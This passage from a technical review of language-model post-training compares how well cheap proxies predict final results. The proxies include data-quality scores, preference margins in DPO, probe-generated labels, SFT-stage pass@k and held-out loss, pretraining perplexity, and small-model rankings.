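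Scoring a large pool also takes a lot of compute. If a scoring pass takes a third of the compute of a training pass, and the model trains for two passes as in Ivison and colleagues' work, scoring 5.8 million examples takes as much compute as training on about 970,000 of the same length. For a team that selects just 10,000 examples, scoring would take almost 100 times as much compute as training. RDS+ was worth its extra compute only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. That threshold would be lower for a team that reuses the scores for several projects.

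Many papers compare a selected subset with the full pool instead of with a random subset of equal size. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports that models trained on a selected 10% beat the full-data model on nearly every test, and takes this as a sign of redundancy and noise in the full data. But random subsets can also beat the full pool. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) tests random subsets of 10,000 examples from pools of 52,000, 70,000 and 100,000, averaged over five seeds. The random subsets beat the full pools by 2.7, 1.4 and 0.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but lost by 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Beating the full pool may therefore show only that the model needed less training.

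*H-MSAE* (2026) passes the stricter test. Its method selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tulu 3 SFT data by combining quality scores with broad coverage of concepts. At three model sizes, models trained on this subset beat those trained on random subsets and on the full data. This is good evidence that the filter works on Tulu 3, but it doesn't show that the same score would rank Tulu 3 correctly against another dataset.

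### Ranking whole datasets

*OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is the largest test of dataset rankings. It fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on more than 120 public SFT datasets, one at a time and with fixed settings, and computed rank correlations between data scores and benchmark results.

Average response length had a rank correlation of 0.81 with results in mathematics, the highest reported, but −0.29 in code. A model's estimate of whether a question needs multi-step thinking correlated negatively with results in mathematics (−0.69) and positively in code (0.54). The clarity of the questions also correlated negatively with mathematics results (−0.51). Scores that rated the question and answer together, such as correctness and completeness, consistently correlated positively with results.

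The figure for length may partly reflect other differences between the datasets. They differed in size and nobody equalised the number of training tokens, so longer responses also meant more training. Longer responses may also indicate a newer dataset. Recent mathematics datasets often contain long solutions copied from strong reasoning models, and average results in mathematics rose from about 35 for datasets released in 2023 to about 56 for those from late 2025. Padding the answers in an old dataset would make them longer without adding solutions from a stronger model.

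The datasets are also far from independent. *OpenDataArena* traced the sources of 70 leading datasets and found them heavily interlinked, with the same few collections recurring. Some datasets contained benchmark questions, which can raise a model's results without making the data better.

No score that ignores the base model can predict results well if different base models rank the datasets differently. The team compared the rankings for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. If two models' rankings correlate at ρ, then a single score that predicts both equally well can correlate with each at no more than

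√[(1 + ρ) / 2]

| Domain | Correlation between the two models' rankings | Highest possible correlation for one score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Science | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Code | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| General | −0.32 | 0.58 |

The comparison covered only leading datasets, and the general results were close together, so range restriction and noise probably explain part of the disagreement. But a team choosing among leading datasets faces the same difficulty.

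Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DataPrep-Bench*, tested 18 scores in six fields on three base models. Their own score measures how far a dataset lies from a trusted dataset in the same field. With both converted to embeddings, the squared distance is

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

which is zero if the two have the same distribution. This score had the strongest correlation in four fields, and it was the only one above 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine together. No score worked reliably in finance or law, and many changed sign from one field or base model to another.

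These are Pearson correlations, not rank correlations, and each uses only 8 to 14 datasets. With eight datasets, a correlation must reach 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Testing 18 scores in six fields on three models gives 324 correlations, of which about 16 would be significant by chance. Only one of the eight candidate datasets in the medical group was medical. If it gave much better results than the others, a score could correlate strongly with the results just by being higher for medical text.

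Even a perfect ranking of datasets doesn't show whether adding any of them improves a model, as another experiment by Liang and colleagues demonstrates. They used twelve automated methods to turn finance textbooks into questions and answers, then added each result to the same 15,000 general examples. All twelve additions improved Llama 3.1 8B's finance score, from 15.1 to between 27.4 and 36.5. Only two improved Qwen2.5 7B's, which was 57.8 without them. Yet the order of the twelve datasets by score was similar for both models, with a rank correlation of 0.72 calculated from the published averages. In science, every addition made Llama worse. A team should therefore include training without any added dataset among the options it compares.

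All these results come from skill benchmarks run after SFT, so they would not show whether short or easy examples hurt later reinforcement learning or whether the model picked up unwanted traits from its data.

### When weak responses make good preference data

In SFT the model imitates the responses, so their quality should matter a lot. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with responses from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Training the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B on these responses helped only when the model that wrote them was stronger than Tulu, and the gain rose steadily with that model's strength.

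The results were different for preference training. The researchers took preferred responses from a small model and rejected ones from an even smaller model, with no judge to check which was better. They then used DPO on these pairs to train the same Tulu model, whose average over 11 benchmarks was 57.2.

| Preferred and rejected responses from | Preferred writer's own average | Tulu's average after DPO |
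|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 preference data | Many models, some far larger | 63.0 |

Training on Qwen2.5 3B's preferred responses worked just as well as training on the original data, although GPT-4o gave them a lower average score (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). Ranking these datasets by the quality of their preferred responses would have put the original data first.

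Geng and colleagues' explanation, the delta learning hypothesis, is that a model can learn which way to improve from the difference between two responses, even if it already writes better than both. In their simplest demonstration, they counted bold headings, of which Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used 5.9 per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two, it used 81.1, and reversing the preference lowered this to 1.1. The experiment shows that DPO extrapolates strongly and can go much too far.

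They also proved a version for logistic regression, a simple model that separates two classes with a straight boundary. Let a be the student's alignment with the correct boundary, from −1 to 1, and let c and r be the alignments of the teachers that supply the preferred and rejected labels. The useful part of the training signal is

(c − r) × (1 − a²)

One factor depends only on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is. The other depends on the student and falls from 0.75 at a = 0.5 to 0.19 at a = 0.9, so the same pair of teachers gives the better student about a quarter of the signal. Training succeeds if this signal outweighs the teachers' errors that reinforce the student's own, and in high dimensions such errors are usually small.

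Geng and colleagues tested whether the size of the gap predicts results by building 21 preference datasets, one for every pair among seven Qwen2.5 models. Tulu's average score after DPO rose with the average gap in GPT-4o ratings between the two models' responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. The relation holds across whole datasets, although all of them used responses from the Qwen2.5 family and trained the same model. As with the reward-model benchmark under PPO, the gap was useful for ruling out poor candidates but not for choosing among good ones.

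There were exceptions even below the plateau. Pairing responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made Tulu worse than it was before DPO. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell during that training. Geng and colleagues suspect this does the most harm when both responses are much better than Tulu's own, because Tulu then learns to avoid good behaviour.

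### What the margin does in DPO

DPO's gradient shows why a pair's rating margin and its usefulness can differ. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, let

u = β × [log(policy probability of y⁺ / reference probability of y⁺) − log(policy probability of y⁻ / reference probability of y⁻)]

This is the policy's own margin. DPO minimises −log σ(u), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), so each step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

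β × σ(−u) × [gradient of log probability of y⁺ − gradient of log probability of y⁻]

The formula for a pair's weight doesn't include the judge's margin. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so u is zero and every pair has weight σ(0) = 0.5, whether the judge scored the two responses half a point apart or five points apart.

The margin still matters indirectly because a larger one makes the label more likely to be right. If the label is right with probability p, the average initial step is 2p − 1 times the step for a correct label, because a wrong label reverses the step. If p follows the Bradley–Terry formula, margins of 0.2, 1, 2 and 4 give 10%, 46%, 76% and 96% of the full step. The benefit levels off at larger margins, much as the results did in the 21 datasets.

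Large margins also have a drawback. If the rejected response is obviously bad, the policy soon separates the two responses and u grows. The weight σ(−u) falls to 0.12 at u = 2 and to 0.02 at u = 4, after which the policy learns almost nothing from the pair.

DPO may make both responses in a small-margin pair less likely. If the log probability of the preferred response falls by 2 and that of the rejected one falls by 5, u rises by 3β and the loss falls, even though the preferred response is now only about one-seventh as likely as before. Pairs of similar responses are prone to this because raising one and lowering the other pulls the same parameters in nearly opposite directions.

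In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the usual practice of discarding pairs with small rating margins. They divided UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, into three groups by margin and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Larger margins gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which supports the practice.

Their alternative, MixDPO, applies DPO to the larger-margin pairs first and then uses the 7,387 pairs with the smallest margins for SFT on the preferred responses. SFT directly raises the probability of those responses without pushing the model away from rejected ones. Adding the SFT stage improved the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate over the same DPO stage alone. The small-margin pairs therefore contained useful responses, even though DPO couldn't make good use of the comparisons.

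MixDPO's gain over ordinary DPO did not hold on every benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, it scored higher on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 (14.4 against 9.4) but lower on Arena Hard (16.6 against 20.4). The AlpacaEval score also depended on the margin below which MixDPO sends pairs to SFT. Raising this cut-off from 0.5 to 1 reduced the score to 6.5, and raising it to 1.5 reduced it to 3.8.

### Repairing instructions instead of filtering pairs

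A pair may also be poor because of its instruction. If an instruction is ambiguous or lacks the text it refers to, no response to it can be very good. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, sampled many responses to each of 1,500 UltraFeedback instructions and found that both the best and the worst responses were better when the instruction was clearer and more complete.

The model being trained then wrote two responses to each of 32,000 instructions, and a reward model scored them. If the lower score fell below a threshold, GPT-4o criticised the instruction against a list of criteria and rewrote it, up to three times. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B.

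| Data for DPO | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original pairs | 11.9 |
| Original pairs, filtered by reward | 9.0 |
| Pairs selected by response reward, length and reward gap | 8.6 |
| Pairs with rewritten instructions | 18.8 |

Here the reward score helped identify prompts to repair, but filtering by it made results worse, perhaps partly because filtering leaves fewer pairs. With Mistral 7B, rewriting raised the same win rate only from 13.0 to 14.6, and average scores on two other benchmarks fell slightly. The experiment shows that rewriting helped, but it doesn't show that datasets with better instructions give better results. Across the mathematics datasets in *OpenDataArena*, clearer questions went with worse results. The two findings are compatible because rewriting changes the instructions within one dataset, while separate datasets also differ in other ways.

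### How many true labels is a cheap label worth?

A team may have plenty of response pairs but few judgments from the people whose preferences it cares about. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) fitted a probe to 500 labelled pairs, used it to label 50,000 more, and trained on those labels. The probe is a simple linear formula that predicts whether a response is a preferred one from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the text.

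On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, the probe agreed with the original labels 57% to 62% of the time. This is not far below the rate at which human annotators agree with one another on this data, which is about 63%. Language models of up to 14 billion parameters did no better than guessing when asked to judge the same pairs of answers directly.

The researchers then compared DPO on the 50,000 probe labels with DPO on smaller numbers of original labels. A language model judged the responses to 500 prompts. The table gives the probe-trained model's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

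| Model | 500 true labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

True labels overtook the probe's labels between 1,000 and 2,500 for four of the models. For Gemma, the two were level at 500 and true labels led at 1,000. Each difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so the results at 1,000 are close to a tie, but those at 2,500 are clear.

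A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. If a share q of N labels is correct and the errors are random, the average signal shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1 while the noise stays about the same. The labels are then worth about

N × (2q − 1)²

correct ones. For 50,000 labels, this comes to 1,000 at 57% accuracy, 2,000 at 60% and 2,900 at 62%. The formula is optimistic about a probe whose errors follow a pattern, since more labels don't average such errors away.

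A control with random labels casts doubt on Galatolo and Beloucif's claim that IPO, a variant of DPO, is the most robust to the probe's errors. They base the claim on IPO models trained on probe labels, which often matched or beat those trained on all 50,000 original labels. But on UltraFeedback, for four of the five models, the probe-trained IPO model won or tied only 8% to 22% of comparisons with the one trained on random labels. If random labels beat the probe's, a win over the original labels is weak evidence that the probe is good. With DPO, the probe-trained models beat those trained on random labels in nearly every setting, so the DPO crossover is the more trustworthy result.

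## Does performance after one training stage predict performance after the next?

Teams that train in stages already test their models after SFT, so using the SFT checkpoint's score as a proxy takes almost no extra work. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Feiyang Kang, Michael Kuchnik and colleagues describe companies where one group handles SFT and another handles reinforcement learning, each with its own metrics. The SFT group then works to raise its score, but the gain only matters if it remains after reinforcement learning.

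### SFT followed by RLVR on hundreds of models

Kang and colleagues used more than a million GPU-hours to study this question with three starting models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the mathematics examples in the Llama-Nemotron dataset, whose solutions came from two stronger reasoning models, then trained it with GRPO on problems from the MATH benchmark's training set. For Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Base, they used AceReason 1.1 for SFT and DeepScaleR for GRPO.

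The final score was pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, averaged over 64 answers per problem and seven mathematics benchmarks: MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC, Olympiad, Minerva and two sets of AIME competition problems (1983 to 2024, and 2025). Each GRPO run took up to five days on a machine with eight GPUs. The researchers repeated GRPO at least four times per recipe, tested at least four checkpoints and kept the best result. With only one run per recipe, noise would weaken the correlations.

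In one set of experiments, the researchers drew all the SFT data from the same dataset and varied the number of examples and epochs (passes over the data). In the other, they fixed the settings and varied the data, choosing the shortest solutions, the longest, random ones or mixtures. The table gives rank correlations between each of three measurements taken after SFT and the final score.

| What varied | Starting model | SFT checkpoints | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
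|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Llama 3 8B | 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Settings | Mistral NeMo 12B | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Data | Llama 3 8B | 17 | 0.69 | Not applicable | 0.94 |
| Data | Mistral NeMo 12B | 12 | 0.70 | Not applicable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is the model's loss on SFT examples that it did not train on.

The correlations are uncertain because there are so few checkpoints. In the first row, Fisher's interval runs from 0.40 to 0.91 for pass@1 and from 0.86 to 0.98 for pass@64. In the second, the intervals are 0.30 to 0.95 and 0.69 to 0.98. But pass@64 did better in all four rows, and its advantage is more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest because both measurements come from the same checkpoints.

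To predict the actual final score, a team has to calibrate the proxy with a few GRPO runs. With three such runs on the Llama model, pass@64 gave an average R-squared of 0.80 across settings and 0.89 across datasets, compared with 0.48 and 0.40 for pass@1.

### How a better SFT score can lead to a worse final model

Repeating the same examples can raise the score after SFT without raising the score after GRPO. Mistral's accuracy after SFT kept improving for up to four epochs, but its accuracy after GRPO stopped improving after two. On MATH-500, a Llama model trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower after SFT than one trained on repeated examples, but 5.94% higher after GRPO. In most experiments, though, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after GRPO.

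Training on short examples has a similar effect. The shortest solutions in a dataset resemble what the model already writes, so the model learns them quickly and its SFT score rises faster than with random examples. GRPO then improves the score much less, and the final score is lower. This is a problem for teams that filter SFT data, because many selection methods favour simple or similar examples, as Kang and colleagues point out.

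For Qwen3, the score after SFT barely predicted the final score after GRPO. More SFT made the model substantially more accurate before GRPO but usually left the final score unchanged or lowered it. Training on the longest solutions, or on 10,000 of the longest plus 10,000 of the shortest, improved the final score, but several other datasets made it worse than if the model had skipped SFT. The researchers left Qwen3 out of their correlations because most of its final scores were close together. The high figures in the table therefore come from two models on which SFT made a clear difference, and a team working with a model like Qwen3 can't count on getting similar ones.

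### What 64 answers reveal that one does not

Researchers estimate pass@k by sampling n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the correct ones, c. The estimate is the average over problems of

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 0.44. It is too low on average, whereas the formula with C is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true value.

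Two checkpoints can have the same pass@1 and very different pass@64. Suppose a team tests two such checkpoints on 100 problems. The last column of the table shows how often a group of 16 answers, the size Kang and colleagues used in GRPO, would contain both correct and incorrect answers.

| Chance that one answer is correct | Problems for checkpoint A | Problems for checkpoint B | Chance of a mixed group |
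|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 0 | 10 | 81% |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | Over 99% |
| 2% | 0 | 50 | 28% |
| 0% | 75 | 20 | 0% |

Both checkpoints have a pass@1 of 20%. Checkpoint A reliably solves some problems and never solves the others, except for ten in between, so its pass@64 is 25%. Checkpoint B's pass@64 is 66%, mainly because there are 50 problems that it rarely solves, and it has a 73% chance of solving each of them at least once in 64 attempts.

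Mixed groups are the only ones from which GRPO learns. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, write the weight that GRPO gives to a response, called its advantage, as

(reward − group's mean reward) / (group's standard deviation + a tiny constant)

If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.9 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. In a pass over the 100 problems, checkpoint B would get a usable signal from about 42 and checkpoint A from 10. If GRPO made the model reliable on exactly the problems it could already solve within 64 attempts, A would end at 25% and B at 66%. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows why pass@64 can reveal a difference that pass@1 doesn't.

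For a short GRPO run, a careful pass@64 test could use a good part of the compute that the proxy is supposed to save, unless the team uses fewer problems or a smaller k. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem, which would be 256,000 answers for 1,000 problems. GRPO with groups of 16 generates that many in one pass over 16,000 prompts.

### Held-out loss and its limits

Held-out loss takes far less compute to measure, since it needs only one forward pass per example and no sampling. It is useful for detecting overtraining. When a model trains repeatedly on the same examples, its accuracy may keep rising while its loss on unseen solutions starts to increase, because it assigns less and less probability to methods it hasn't memorised. Reinforcement learning needs some variety in how the model solves problems. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any checkpoint that has both lower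 accuracy and higher loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@k.

The comparison is only fair when the checkpoints learned from the same kind of data. Loss on a held-out set has two parts:

loss = unpredictability of the examples + distance between the examples and the model

Suppose short solutions have an unpredictability of 0.3 per token and long, exploratory ones 0.6. A model that fits its short solutions poorly, at a distance of 0.2, has a loss of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A model that fits its long solutions well, at a distance of 0.05, has a loss of 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65. The first model has the lower loss only because short solutions are easier to predict. Testing both models on the same held-out set doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the set will resemble one model's training data more than the other's.

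Held-out loss can also mislead a team that plans no reinforcement learning. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes SFT for agents, models that act over several steps, on questions that require combining facts. In 10 of 11 runs, the held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the best success rate always came from the third epoch or later. The researchers therefore chose checkpoints by task success. This fits the mathematics results, where accuracy after SFT also kept improving while the loss rose. Extra epochs may be worthwhile if SFT is the last stage but may do harm if GRPO follows.

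### Harder tests of pass@k

The idea behind pass@k is easiest to test on a task where the experimenter controls what the model has learned. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models then had to carry out sequences of two to four operations. Qu prepared six SFT checkpoints of each model, some of which had practised the operations only separately. Qu then measured pass@64 on 150 new problems and ran GRPO with three seeds.

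Nine of the 18 checkpoints had a pass@64 above zero, and all nine improved after GRPO. Of the other nine, eight still solved nothing. The exception was a Gemma model, whose pass@1 rose from zero to 48%. Qu found in the training logs that, before GRPO, this model could solve 6 of its 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. Those six prompts were enough for learning to start, even though the model had solved none of the 150 test problems. The practical lesson is to measure pass@k on the prompts that the reinforcement learning stage will use.

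Qu's results also show that testing the skills separately is no substitute for testing them together. Two of the checkpoints that never improved could perform each operation perfectly in isolation. Pass@64 had little advantage over pass@1 in this experiment. Among the nine checkpoints with some success before GRPO, the rank correlation with final accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is 0.98 for pass@64 and 0.97 for pass@1. Those checkpoints ranged from almost no success to near-perfect performance, and almost any measure would rank such a varied group well.

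Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, report less favourable results on logic puzzles. They kept the SFT data fixed, varied the formula for the SFT loss and put all 19 resulting models through the same GRPO training. For Qwen3 1.7B, the formula with the best score after SFT had the worst score after GRPO. That formula ignores every token the model considers unlikely, so it probably makes the model more confident in what it would have written anyway. Ranking the models by pass@k with large k, or by majority voting over many answers, didn't always match the final ranking either.

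Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that SFT can teach a model the first step of a teacher's solution even when the model is very unlikely to continue as the teacher did. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own continuations, so it takes the first step and then fails to complete the solution. They therefore give each token a weight that depends on how likely the model is, compared with the teacher, to write the rest of the solution. This often didn't raise the SFT score, so a team selecting by that score could easily have rejected the method, but it improved the result after GRPO. In a test where GRPO used a different collection of puzzles, Qwen3 1.7B reached 38.3% accuracy with the weighting and 13.1% with ordinary SFT.

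*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports no significant correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO at any value of k. The sample may have been too small to detect one, but another result in the paper suggests why the two might be unrelated. Accuracy after GRPO was 69.3% when SFT came first, using just eight deliberately corrupted examples that taught the form of a solution but not its content, and 35.0% with GRPO alone. If SFT mainly teaches the format, two checkpoints that have both learned it may do equally well after GRPO even if their accuracy after SFT differs.

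Coverage, the range of problems that a model can solve given many attempts, also changes during reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, so the trained model was more reliable on a narrower set of problems. On a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Adding code to the training data reversed the change in coverage on a programming benchmark. A higher pass@1 after one round of reinforcement learning is therefore not evidence that the model has more room to improve in the next.

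### Code, tools and preference training

Kang and colleagues studied only mathematics and GRPO. Work in other fields supports their warning about SFT scores better than it supports their remedy, because no one in those fields has published rank correlations for pass@k over a comparable number of checkpoints.

*From SFT to RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find security flaws in code. The model passed a test item only if it recognised both the flaw in a program and its absence in the repaired version. More SFT epochs kept improving the results of DPO and ORPO, a related method without a reference model. But GRPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint shrank with more SFT epochs and eventually became negative. Whether an SFT score is a reasonable proxy can therefore depend on the next training stage. A plausible reason is that DPO learns from fixed pairs and depends less than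 GRPO on the model finding new solutions during training.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues saw an even sharper failure when they taught a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model to run code while solving mathematics problems. They started reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoints after epochs 1, 8 and 16. The last checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the middle one, but training from the first and last eventually collapsed. They recommend choosing the checkpoint by pass@k and response length, but three checkpoints are too few to establish a rule, and neither measure directly tests the problem they diagnosed in the last one. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and this mismatch was about five times as large for the last checkpoint as for the middle one.

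Sometimes the next stage removes most of the difference between checkpoints. *PRIOR* compares three SFT checkpoints of a model that uses tools to answer questions about images. They scored 59.3, 47.4 and 43.5 before GRPO and 67.7, 67.7 and 66.2 after it. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from about 16 points to 1.5, little more than the variation between seeds that the paper reports. When the researchers tested the final models without tools, the checkpoint with the highest SFT score finished last, with 67.7 against 70.6 and 68.9.

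Preference training can also enlarge a small difference. According to *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), lowering the SFT learning rate moderately improved the SFT checkpoints. After SimPO, another preference method, the advantage grew to about 5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6 for Mistral, with the settings of the preference stage unchanged. The SFT scores ranked the two learning rates correctly but were a poor guide to the size of the final difference.

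### Predictions from the untrained model's answers

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, a team might predict its result before any training. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, tried this with pairs of models before and after RLVR. They asked how many answers the untrained model needs to match a given number from the trained one, and fitted

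answers from untrained model ≈ α × (answers from trained model)^β

If α is 4 and β is 1, the untrained model's pass@4 predicts the trained model's pass@1. The best exponent β was about 1 for a science test and a test of instruction following, and about 0.6 for MATH-500. An exponent of 0.6 means that the trained model's advantage shrank as both models gave more answers. The method also selects how to sample from the untrained model, for example at a higher or lower temperature.

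On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used to develop the rule, the predictions of the trained model's scores were off by an average of 3.4 points across four benchmarks. A baseline that used only the untrained model's greedy answers, produced by always picking the most likely next token, was off by 3.7 points, which is not a statistically significant difference. The rule was more useful across seven models from three families.

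| Method | What it needs from reinforcement learning | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy baseline | Nothing | 7.0 |
| Rule | Nothing | 5.1 |
| Rule | Results for other models | 4.2 |
| Rule | The target model's own result on one benchmark | 4.4 |

The baseline's figure is calculated from the published averages. The error was 5.0 points on four new benchmarks, though it reached 13.5 for one model on one of them.

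An average error of 4.2 points is too large for most choices between recipes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, predictions with that average error will correctly rank two recipes that truly differ by 3 points about 66% of the time. The ranking would be more reliable if the errors were mostly shared, as they may be when all the recipes start from one model, but Sun and colleagues compared models and benchmarks, not competing recipes. They say the rule describes the training they studied and is not a general predictor.

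### Perplexity and the step from pretraining to SFT

The same question arises one stage earlier, when a team chooses a pretrained model to fine-tune. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text, so lower is better. Larger models have lower perplexity and usually do better after fine-tuning, which has given perplexity a reputation as a good predictor. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether it predicts fine-tuning performance among models of equal size.

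They continued the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, using 100 billion tokens each time. The variants differed in the mixture of text, how it was filtered and labelled, and whether the model was trained to predict the next token, fill in missing passages, or do both. They then fine-tuned the variants on three kinds of task: common-sense reasoning, answering questions from supplied documents, and answering questions from memory. The table gives decision accuracy over all 1,225 pairs of variants, where guessing would give 50%.

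| Measurement before SFT | Common sense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next token | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score, common sense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot score, with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

A few-shot score is the model's accuracy when the prompt contains one or a few solved examples and there is no fine-tuning.

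Ordinary perplexity picked the worse model about two times in three. Reversing its predictions would have given a fairly good proxy, but only for this group of candidates. Models pretrained to fill in gaps are likely to be worse at predicting the next token, and in this experiment that pretraining helped with fine-tuning. A team comparing text mixtures under a single objective has no reason to expect the same reversal. Testing the model on the target task didn't guarantee a good prediction either. On questions answered from memory, the few-shot score picked the model that would do better after fine-tuning slightly less often than guessing would.

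*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why loss can fail to predict later success. It argues that the success of later training, and of best-of-N, depends on the probability that the pretrained model gives to good responses. Loss averages the logarithms of probabilities, so a few prompts with very unlikely good responses can dominate it. Suppose one model gives the good response a log probability of −3 on every prompt, while another gives it −2 on 99 prompts and −200 on the last. The first model has the lower average loss (3.0 versus about 4.0), but with 16 attempts per prompt it produces the good response 56% of the time, versus 89% for the second.

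Zeng and colleagues got their best results by training a classifier on all five measurements. It ordered 73% to 75% of pairs correctly, and a classifier trained on one kind of task worked nearly as well on the others. Accuracy rose from near chance for the fifth of pairs with the closest final scores to about 90% for the fifth with the widest gaps. The classifier was better at shortlisting than at ordering pairs, because the best model was always among the seven or eight it ranked highest. The method requires a team to have already fine-tuned some models, 30 in this experiment.

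## Do rankings from small models hold for large ones?

A team can run a whole training recipe on a small model, but a larger model may respond to the same recipe differently. Researchers have measured this risk best in pretraining, so the evidence below starts there. There are fewer experiments on alignment training, and in some of them the ranking of recipes reversed in larger models.

### Pretraining text at 14 sizes

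*DataDecide*, the pretraining study described earlier, ranked 25 text collections by the average accuracy of models trained on them across ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The models had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters. The ranking from the 150-million-parameter models matched the ranking from the billion-parameter models on about 80% of pairs of collections.

A decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.6, or a Pearson correlation of about 0.81 if the scores are normally distributed. This is a strong result, because in the simple model given earlier, a team with ten candidates needs a correlation of 0.76 to match five full runs. But the candidates varied widely, from lightly filtered web text to the top 3% of documents by a quality score, and a team choosing between two similar mixtures should expect lower accuracy. The target models were also only about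 seven times the size of the proxies.

Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used. For the same amount of compute, a larger model stopped partway predicted about as well as a smaller one trained to the end.

Ranking at a single size has an obvious weakness. If one collection starts behind but improves faster with size, the small models will favour the wrong one. A team can try to catch such crossovers by fitting a scaling law, a curve through the results at several sizes, and extending it to the target. Magnusson and colleagues did this in two steps, with C as the compute used in training:

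loss = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / [1 + e^(−k × (loss − L₀))] + b

They tried eight variants of this method, and none gave better decisions for its compute than ranking at one size. The trend lines often crossed, but it was hard to tell real crossovers from noise. A likely reason the method did no better is that the version above requires estimating seven quantities for every collection, and each estimate adds error to the comparison.

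The choice of benchmark mattered more. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Predicting the ranking on HellaSwag, where models pick the most plausible continuation of a text, required far more compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained versions of the target models predicted the ranking better than guessing.

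Some benchmarks became predictable when the researchers measured the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer instead of measuring its accuracy. Better data may raise that probability from 1% to 5% while accuracy stays at zero. Measuring probability raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80% on two code benchmarks. It helped on two mathematics benchmarks only when the researchers also scored the large models by probability. This matters for alignment training, where teams care a great deal about mathematics and the target is nearly always accuracy.

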